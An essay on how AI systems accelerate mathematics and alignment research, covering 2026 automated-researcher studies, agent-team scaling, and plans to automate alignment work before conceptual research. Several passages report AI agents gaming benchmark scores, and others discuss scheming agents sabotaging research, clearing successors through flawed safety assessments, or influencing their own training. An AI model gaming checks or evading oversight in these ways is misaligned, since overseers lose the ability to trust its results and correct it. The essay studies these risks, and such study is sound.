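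Grace argued that growth would let researchers do more with each year, even if, as Yudkowsky feared, it left them less time before somebody builds unsafe AI. On her view, the effect of growth is more like gaining time than losing it, and projects that are hard to divide among many people gain the most.

Growth can free only a limited amount of time for thinking. Suppose a theorist works 50 hours a week, spending 20 on hard thinking and the rest on travel, forms, teaching and looking things up. If better tools and more assistants free ten of those other hours for thinking, a five-year problem takes three years and four months. If they free all 30, it takes two years, and after that only faster thinking can help. Grace recognised that growth might speed up most activities without speeding up thought, which was a fair description of most technology when she wrote.

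AI changes how long conceptual work takes because a computer can now do some of the thinking. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is a well-documented example. It says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

On the night of August 3, 2026, a Claude agent gave one of its sub-agents an idea for limiting how many zeros could lie off the line. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces what followed. The sub-agent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object to reach a result by a route its instructions had not suggested. The work was serial, because the sub-agent could build on what it had learned in earlier messages, but it took only 54 messages and three hours and 34 minutes.

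That summer, Claude improved on a famous partial result about the Riemann hypothesis, though it did not prove the hypothesis itself. Anthropic reported that Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

AI models also need less help of the kind that Grossmann gave Einstein. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a construction from ergodic theory that he had used in unexpected places throughout his career. OpenAI's model used it to solve two of the October problems, which Sauer thought could hardly have been less related. A person would need to have read Sauer's papers, or know somebody who had, to think of using it.

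### What the mathematics of 2026 shows about speed

OpenAI's October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they could lie. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver of the strip. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole Riemann hypothesis.

They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

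Three days later Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI followed with its own proof. Herbst (2026) explains in *167 Years, Then a Week* that computer scientists had treated this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart, and it implies that the permanent of a matrix, which looks almost the same as the familiar determinant, takes vastly more additions and multiplications to compute as the matrix grows.

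In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Counterexamples, which can come from a lucky search, made up only a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. People had also named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long in advance, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so AI companies did not simply pick whichever famous problems turned out to be easy.

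A better objection is that much of the longest chain was already complete. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. But Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, stresses the years of human research that came before. For example, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had found in 2013 how a related set of equations might break down inside a cylinder.

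Even so, the models completed some chains of new results very quickly. A proof in the October release settled a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, it depends on two other new results in the release, and four other papers there cite the result on the zeta function. Among human mathematicians, the second step usually comes only after the first author has published and someone else has read the paper.

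This weakens the part of Soares's argument that relies on the history of mathematics. Anyone who now expects a conjecture as hard as Weil's to take decades has to explain why AI would not shorten the work, as it has for many other conjectures.

It is less clear whether the models invent new concepts or combine old ones unusually well. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody knows yet which this proof contains. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to turn the proof into ordinary prose, but dismissed the attempt as unreadable after it passed 250,000 pages.

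The October paper on the zeta function is short enough to read, at 199 pages. It introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. One mathematician quoted by Leech and colleagues saw little originality in the paper, but Sauer called the solutions that used his construction deeply creative.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argues that the new ideas will have many further uses if and when mathematicians understand them. For some purposes in AI safety, understanding the proof might not matter. If a theorem stated that a certain design can never deceive its users, people could rely on a computer to check the proof, however long it was, but they would still have to understand the statement. In Lean, the statement of the October result on the zeta function takes nine lines and uses a definition that mathematicians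 had already agreed on. Nobody has written a comparable formal statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe.

### Finding the right problem

People chose the problems in all these cases. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew, a mathematician in Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. Claude Fable 5 then found a counterexample. OpenAI drew up its list of 4,000 problems. People also contributed to the strategy for the Riemann hypothesis. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

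Stating problems precisely has itself become a bottleneck. Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on open mathematical problems, lists 57,410 of them. So far 1,939, or about 3%, have a statement in Lean that a proof checker can use. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that AI is using up the good open problems faster than people can replace them. He adds that researchers may stop sharing promising directions, since even a rumour can now set off a rush to solve the problem first. That would seriously hinder any plan to hand alignment problems to outsiders, which only works if people publish the problems.

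The AI systems have shown some judgement about what to work on. Claude's sub-agent abandoned the idea it had been given and found a better one, and after failing in its attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude produced a result on a related problem. Mathematicians already had a measure of progress on that problem, so everyone could see that 67.2% was better than 41.6%, but there is no such measure for a new definition of "goal". Yudkowsky expects the methods behind these proofs to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which would leave out much of agent foundations.

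The closest thing to AI-conducted research in agent foundations this year may be an attempt to supply open problems the field lacks. A mathematician who took part in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* was writing a survey to draw colleagues into AI safety. While he worked on it, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems, organised into eight research agendas, which he has put online for others to work on. The collection is useful if even a tenth of the problems are worth solving, and outside specialists now have tools that might solve some of them in hours. But it is hard to tell which ones are worth solving. MIRI's early problems could be precise and mathematically interesting and still turn out to have little to do with real AI systems.

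AI could also help with the search for definitions. A theorist might spend a week on each draft of a definition, testing it on examples such as bottle caps and evolution and working out what it implies. An AI system could do most of that overnight, perhaps returning a proof that the definition has some absurd consequence. If the theorist then needed one working day to think about what had gone wrong and write the next draft, 50 drafts would take ten weeks instead of nearly a year.

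The remaining ten weeks would consist almost entirely of the theorist's own judgement. A thousand more agents wouldn't shorten that time, but a colleague who could immediately see why the old draft had failed might.

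## What teams of AI researchers have done on problems with a score

When a program can score each attempt, AI agents can start the next one without waiting for a person's opinion. Two Anthropic studies tested how far teams of agents can take alignment research under that condition. The researchers call such an agent an automated alignment researcher (AAR). It proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results by itself.

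### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale stand-in for people overseeing AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, many of which are wrong. A good training method would get the strong model to use its existing capabilities to answer correctly even where the labels are wrong.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on a team of agents that searched for such a method. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The student had to pick the better of two chatbot answers to the same question. The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

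Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem at the same time. They could post findings on a shared forum, download one another's code and send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Within five days and 800 total agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

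The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the test data helped guide their search.

One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. It bases this estimate on the teacher's confidence and on whether the strong student's prediction stays the same when the question is put differently. It then combines the two models' predictions into corrected labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the process with the improved student's predictions.

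The researchers also took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and tried them on mathematics and code, where the student has to judge whether a solution is correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

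They then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, within the noise. They suspect their way of eliciting the model's opinions was too crude, so this one trial doesn't rule out the method for large models. But the PGR of 0.78 on small models was clearly a poor guide to how well the method would work on a production model.

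### Ten faults that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical task of mitigating ten known faults, each in a small open model that still had plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the literature, and then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

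In each round, an agent read the survey and the team's leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it on a forum for the others. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

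For each benchmark, the program worked out how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easy part of a fault. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero.

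For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had published on at least one of the ten faults and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The team then carried out the ideas and scored them in the same way.

| Fault | Gap closed by the best agent method | Human ideas | Hours until agents passed the best human idea |
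|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a stated goal) | 96% | 5 | 0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying hidden instructions) | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | none | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | none | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | none | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

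The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. The zero for reward hacking means every human idea scored zero, so the agents' first useful method was enough to pass them. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between people and agents, because the people could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods for each fault. The best of 150 attempts would usually beat the best of six even if people and agents had equally good ideas.

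The agents were much cheaper, though. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130 at the study's figure of $4 per agent-hour, not counting the chips. One human idea could cost $1,200, since the researchers were paid $150 an hour. If a program can pick out the good ideas, agents are worth using even when their average idea is no better than a person's.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave when asked plainly. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model could not succeed by contradicting everything.

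Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

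Sonnet was trying to raise this particular audit score, and the audit covers only ten faults, so the result doesn't mean that Sonnet did nine-tenths of Anthropic's work. It is still more encouraging than the trial on Sonnet 4, in which the researchers had carried over a method from tiny models. This time the agent searched on the large model itself.

### Whether agents need different starting points

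In the April study, each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without directions, which did worse. They reached a PGR of a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score.

The researchers measured the variety of the agents' ideas by sorting them into eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working in each family. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family, about 1 bit if five work in one and four in another, and 3.2 bits if all nine work in different families. Without directions, the entropy soon collapsed as the agents gathered around a few similar approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own guesses.

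In the August results, by contrast, 30 teams that each started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also compared teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one human idea, and teams whose agents each had a different one, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with five ideas began with more variety (1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams with a shared idea) but lost this advantage within about 20 methods. By the second half, all the teams were near 0.4 bits. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

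The April comparison used one team for each condition, so part of the difference may be luck. The August tests had many more runs and deserve more weight, but they tested detailed human proposals, whereas the April directions were vague. Wen and colleagues had also tried giving agents a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and this worked much worse than vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work, and agents wasted compute on them.

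It also matters when a team settles on an approach. The August teams had a survey of known methods from the start and reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. For jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, they later switched to a different kind of training when it worked better. A team loses little by settling on a good approach after exploring alternatives. The undirected agents in April may have settled before finding a good one.

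Variety might still help where the usual approach gets stuck. In one run on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising, and the best score rose from 23% to 34%. The same rule made no difference to the score on power seeking. In a separate open-ended audit, however, the surprising method did worse on sycophancy and much better on power seeking. It is hard to draw any conclusion from one run each.

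The evidence on sharing results is also thin. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team working on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In the same set of tests, removing internet access while keeping the literature survey raised the score from 23.3% to 29.4%. Neither gap is good evidence of an effect, because each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs differed by more than these gaps.

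An experiment in *AutoScientists* (2026) gives a better reason than this one test to think that sharing helps. Agents that could not see one another's work found separate improvements but could not combine them. A shared record doesn't stop duplication, however. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), two agents that shared a log of attempts still built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. The log recorded what each agent had finished, but not reliably what it was about to try.

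### What extra agents add

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (November 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues described an experiment close to the one Trammell had proposed, in which larger and larger groups work on the same problem. They used 12 automatically scored tasks, from speeding up programs for AI chips to writing formal proofs. Each agent ran on a fairly small model and had 12 hours.

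When agents worked separately and the researchers kept the best result, adding more agents soon helped less. Depending on the task, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that 100 did, and 50 achieved 81% to 100%. A single team with a shared forum did better at first, but on all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

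Ten teams of ten worked best. They beat one team of 100 on all four of those tasks, by 8% to 30%. They also beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, by 27% on average. That average is inflated by one difficult formal proof, on which the best team scored 54.8 points and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Without that task, the average advantage is about 12%.

Wang and colleagues explain the result with the arithmetic of repeated attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.51. On one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 agents should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or 81.7. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or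 92.1. Working together raises the average, and splitting 100 agents into ten teams gives them ten chances at an unusually high score, while a single team of 100 gets only one.

Very large teams also copy too much. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas in a small team, but it can leave everyone in a large team working on the same solution. Putting one agent in charge worsened results on the tasks for which the researchers reported them, because the other agents had to wait for instructions and could not talk to each other.

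The drop between 64 and 100 agents may not be reliable, since the researchers ran only one to five teams of each large size. In the largest teams, the forum's index also listed only new or unread posts, so a better forum might support a larger team. That would fit Trammell's suggestion that the useful number of researchers depends on the tools for coordinating them.

Agents that never communicate can duplicate each other's work too. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) estimates that 20 separate runs of one model on a set of web-research questions were equivalent to only about 4.6 independent runs, because they found so many of the same documents.

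On the machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that splitting a fixed amount of work between two agents improved the score more than giving it all to one, even though one agent working for longer can learn from more of its own results. Letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Having two agents work together for six hours, which also takes 12 agent-hours, raised it by 5.4 points.

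Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, compared one agent with four separate agents that together had the same budget. The four agents did better on three of four tasks, including a programming contest, where they did 21% better. They did no better on the fourth task, training a small language model. Tan and colleagues think that a single agent becomes attached to its earlier attempts. In the contest, agents' first edits changed around 100 lines, but the single agent was soon changing only a few lines at a time.

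To test this, they took agents that had stopped improving and restarted some of them with only the best solution so far. A single agent that continued improved by 1.6%, while one that restarted improved by 4.5% and a team of four that restarted improved by 9.2%. Restarting also cost little more than half as much. Today's agents therefore make poor use of long runs, and the measured advantage of parallel work would probably shrink if they used long runs better.

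Most of these experiments fix the time and compare the results, so they don't directly measure how much sooner a larger team finishes. *ENPIRE* (2026) gives a more direct example from robotics. Each agent had its own robot to test ideas on, and adding more such pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way to control the robot.

Even work with a perfect score needs several rounds of experiments, and each round takes time, which limits how much adding agents can speed it up. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of AARs could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their own search took 800 agent-hours, which would be 48 minutes each if divided among 1,000 agents. A single training run in the study could take nearly two hours, so few agents would learn anything from their first experiment in that time, and none could build on another agent's result.

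### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer rounds of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. A person or an AI model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder always ran the experiments. The eight tasks included choosing training data and protecting a model against adversarial prompts. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours and run one experiment at a time.

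Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, the model would need about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

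A model that chooses better experiments can learn as much in fewer rounds, which shortens the longest chain of steps. A bigger cluster lets a laboratory run more experiments in each round, but, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results. If skill at choosing experiments carries over to other alignment research, it could save time that extra agents can't.

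The tasks suit AI models in two ways: scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the models know what they are trying to improve. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The drops are not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had been able to see the score. Still, most alignment questions are more like the version without a score.

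The results also don't show that models can invent new concepts. An AI judge found no component that was missing from the existing literature in 540 of the models' final submissions or in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions had no such component either, and 72% of them combined known methods. These problems apparently reward skilful use of existing ideas, which is also how the August agents made most of their progress.

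### Why designing evaluations becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic adds that many cheap attempts may make up for poor research judgement. This works only if the highest-scoring attempts are the ones people would want. A team that tries 150 methods will find whatever raises the score, including things the score's designers never intended to reward.

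Agents sometimes game the score. Chen and colleagues flagged 2.4% of their 1,601 methods for cheating, and they reported none of these as winners. But a method that doesn't cheat can still raise the score on one benchmark without helping on others. In one test, three teams, each with eight agents, tried to improve resistance to jailbreaks as measured by a single benchmark. Each team succeeded on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on three benchmarks that the agents had not used. This is much less likely to happen when a team uses several varied benchmarks.

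Somebody also has to foresee which other qualities the search might damage. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week reducing ten faults in a model with 32 billion parameters. The version with the highest safety score closed 48% of the gap, but it refused too many harmless requests and failed a check the researchers had set up in advance. The best version that passed closed 21.6%.

Even a good set of benchmarks may stop being informative once agents have improved enough on it. For two faults, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the leaderboard and tested them with Petri, the automated auditing tool. On deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the winner improved on the untrained model by 6.6 points, and the middle method improved on it by 6.2.

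With only four methods tested for each fault, it isn't clear whether the gains had stopped or just slowed. If they had stopped, a hundred more agents working on the same benchmarks would raise the score without making the model any safer, and one researcher could do more good than all of them by building a harder test.

Only part of the work of building such a test can be divided among people. They can inspect different examples at the same time, as Chen and colleagues did when they checked about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark they considered. But deciding whether the whole set captures the fault requires considering the examples together. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic evaluation. A team of agents could then start work sooner, but somebody would still have to notice the fault.

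## Plans to automate empirical work first and conceptual work later

Agents that can raise a score but can't choose what to measure may still help people build agents that can make that choice. AI companies are relying on this in their plans to automate alignment experiments first, and then use what they learn to automate the research that nobody can check by experiment.

### From Leike's proposal to the plans of 2026

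A minimum viable product is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied this idea to alignment. He suggested that people might not have to work out how to align a superintelligence if they could build an AI system that was good at alignment research and aligned well enough to help with it. The field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, and such a system would let a company turn computing power into research. Leike also found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to think of one, and wondered how good the best of a million ideas generated by AI would be.

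A year later OpenAI formed a team to pursue the proposal. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the aim as building a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years. Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, but the plan survived.

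Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, restate it for OpenAI, where they are chief executive and chief scientist. They think that to make enough progress on alignment, the company will need AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives alongside its researchers. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains why experiments come first. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise what they learned in training to new situations, and he thinks nobody is likely to develop one soon without help from stronger AI. For now, he argues, testing whether alignment methods have worked may matter even more than the methods themselves.

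Anthropic, where Leike now works, reasons similarly. In April 2026, it observed that its models already help develop their successors, and asked whether they could speed up alignment research as much. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the company has to build a model that is as good at alignment research as its staff, and that they trust to do it even more than they trust themselves. It doesn't have to align a superintelligence directly. If models lack research taste, he would train them on examples of it, or let them try many things and filter the results.

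OpenAI's agents still do little of the work that calls for such taste. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share in August 2026. Planning takes fewer words than code, so its share of output understates its importance. The agents also needed help with more routine work. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

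frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes a division of labour for this stage. AI systems would take every safety problem with a score that anyone can verify, and people would keep the choice of what to measure and the interpretation of surprising results. Even an AI system that people didn't fully trust could do its part, because they could check the score.

That leaves people with a large share of what most researchers call empirical work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) points out that designing a metric is often the hardest part of an experimental project, and groups it with conceptual research because no clear signal shows when somebody has done it well. On this view, companies will automate the rest of empirical work more or less by default, since it needs nearly the same skills as making AI more capable. Cotton-Barratt thinks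 automating conceptual work well would be a far bigger achievement, roughly equivalent to solving the alignment problem.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith gives the fullest case for automating empirical work before conceptual work. He sets a higher standard than Leike's original proposal, asking for AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building such AI should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build this too. They would then have many fast AI researchers to help with the remaining work.

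His argument for starting with experiments goes as follows:

1. People can check empirical alignment research fairly well, much as they check biology or physics. This makes it easier to automate, because they can train AI systems on those checks and notice when something goes wrong.
2. Automated experimenters could then do a huge amount of research on oversight, on transparency and on how models generalise.
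3. With better methods in all three areas, people could safely automate conceptual research as well.

The argument assumes that there are two ways to judge a piece of work. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look at who wrote and reviewed it. A person who can't follow the physics has to rely on the second method. For research done by an AI system, the equivalent of checking who wrote and reviewed the book is to examine how developers trained the system, how it behaves elsewhere and what goes on inside it.

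Automated experimenters could improve both kinds of judgement. For oversight, they could test which methods help people reach right answers in fields where the answers exist. Carlsmith thinks this could work even for predictions about the future. Developers could train a model only on data up to a certain date and see whether people can use it to forecast what happened next. They could also simulate a small civilisation, ask for predictions about it, and then run the simulation forward.

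Tests of generalisation would work in a similar way. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not at level three. They can train a model on level one and see how honestly and accurately it answers level two problems. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well at level three. Agents could repeat this for thousands of skills and look for patterns in what carries over.

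Transparency research, which includes interpretability and checks on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, would have to keep up with the models. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning to catch bad intentions, partly because the models have become much smarter without writing their reasoning down.

Most of this research would divide well among agents. The plan is to build an AI that can do conceptual research before people have done much of it themselves. This might seem circular, but Carlsmith answers that people wouldn't necessarily have to do a lot of physics to build an AI that does physics. He is cautiously optimistic that alignment is similar, and that people can supply whatever new concepts they need to build such an AI.

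He concedes, though, that before anyone relies on such a system, somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of how risky it is, and that this is partly conceptual work. That work has to be done before the AI that is supposed to be good at conceptual work can help.

### The overall safety assessment

In May 2026, Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticized that estimate. They set aside two familiar worries, that the AI agents doing the research might sabotage it or that nobody will find a solution. They are concerned about a case in which the agents aren't plotting anything, but the research looks convincing and everyone wrongly concludes that the next model is safe.

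They describe the plan as a series of rounds. In each round, people and copies of Agent N work on making Agent N+1 safe. At the end, they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming, given all the evidence. If the estimate is high enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work, including on research for Agent N+2.

The assessment must show that the risk is low, and it must be calibrated. If a company made many assessments that each put the risk at 1%, about one in a hundred of the assessed models should be scheming. When the next agent will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough for the following round.

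These rounds must happen in sequence no matter how many agents a company has, because it can't safely use Agent N+1 until someone has assessed it. The risk of error accumulates over the rounds. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten rounds would be about 18%. After the first mistake, a scheming agent would help produce the evidence used to assess its successor.

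Bowkis and colleagues argue that two parts of the assessment are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. One is deciding whether the research measures what people care about. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, so somebody must decide how much the results reveal about the real system. A thousand tests might show that a model is honest about errors in its code, and people could still reasonably disagree about whether it would be honest when lying would save it from replacement.

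Chen and colleagues took this warning into account by choosing faults with public benchmarks, so that a program rather than a fallible person would decide whether a fix had worked. This is a sensible precaution for that study, but someone must still judge beforehand whether a benchmark is a good measure of deception. Anthropic's summary of the study cautions that even the broader audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

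The other hard part is combining evidence from studies that share assumptions.

### Why a hundred studies can count for five

Suppose n studies each estimate how dangerous a model is. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

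The average of m independent studies would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that would be just as informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 studies with a correlation r of 0.2, m is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of studies can be worth more than five independent ones.

| Studies | Worth if r = 0.05 | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
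|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.98 | 1.998 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

This is the same formula as Amdahl's law, with the correlation in place of the serial fraction. Extra studies can't reduce an error that all of them share, just as extra workers can't shorten the serial part of a project.

Ignoring the correlation between studies' errors can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a danger score above 50 is unacceptable, each study has a standard error of 10 points, and 100 studies give an average of 47. If the studies were independent, the average would have a standard error of one point. With normally distributed errors and no other evidence, the chance that the true score is above 50 would be about 1 in 740. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 4.6 points and the chance is about 1 in 4. Running a million studies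 would only reduce the standard error to 4.5 points.

Ten studies with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 5.3 independent ones, more than any number of studies with a correlation of 0.2. A company with limited time might therefore learn more from a few teams that work in different ways than from ten thousand more copies of one agent.

The formula also assumes that somebody knows r. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some shared assumptions are obvious, as when two studies use the same interpretability method, but others are not. Studies can depend on one another as a group even if no two of them are correlated. The pattern of dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

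One way to reduce the problem is to base the assessment on a few key studies. But someone has to choose those studies, and if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its judgement about which evidence matters most.

### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make hidden errors and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect these problems to be worse with AI, and the most important may be how it is trained. If developers reward research that human judges approve of, the agents learn to avoid mistakes that the judges notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that the judges miss.

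Suppose a body of research contains 50 obvious errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 subtle ones that they catch only 10% of the time. Reviewers find 50 of the 100. Training on their verdicts then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often they catch it, which leaves five obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers then find only nine. The number of errors they miss has fallen only from 50 to 41, but the research would seem more than five times as reliable if judged by the number they find.

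AI systems also make mistakes that no person would. An agent that builds a test for scheming might save it as "scheming_test.py", a filename that the model under test could read. This would be easy to fix, but a reviewer might not think to look for it.

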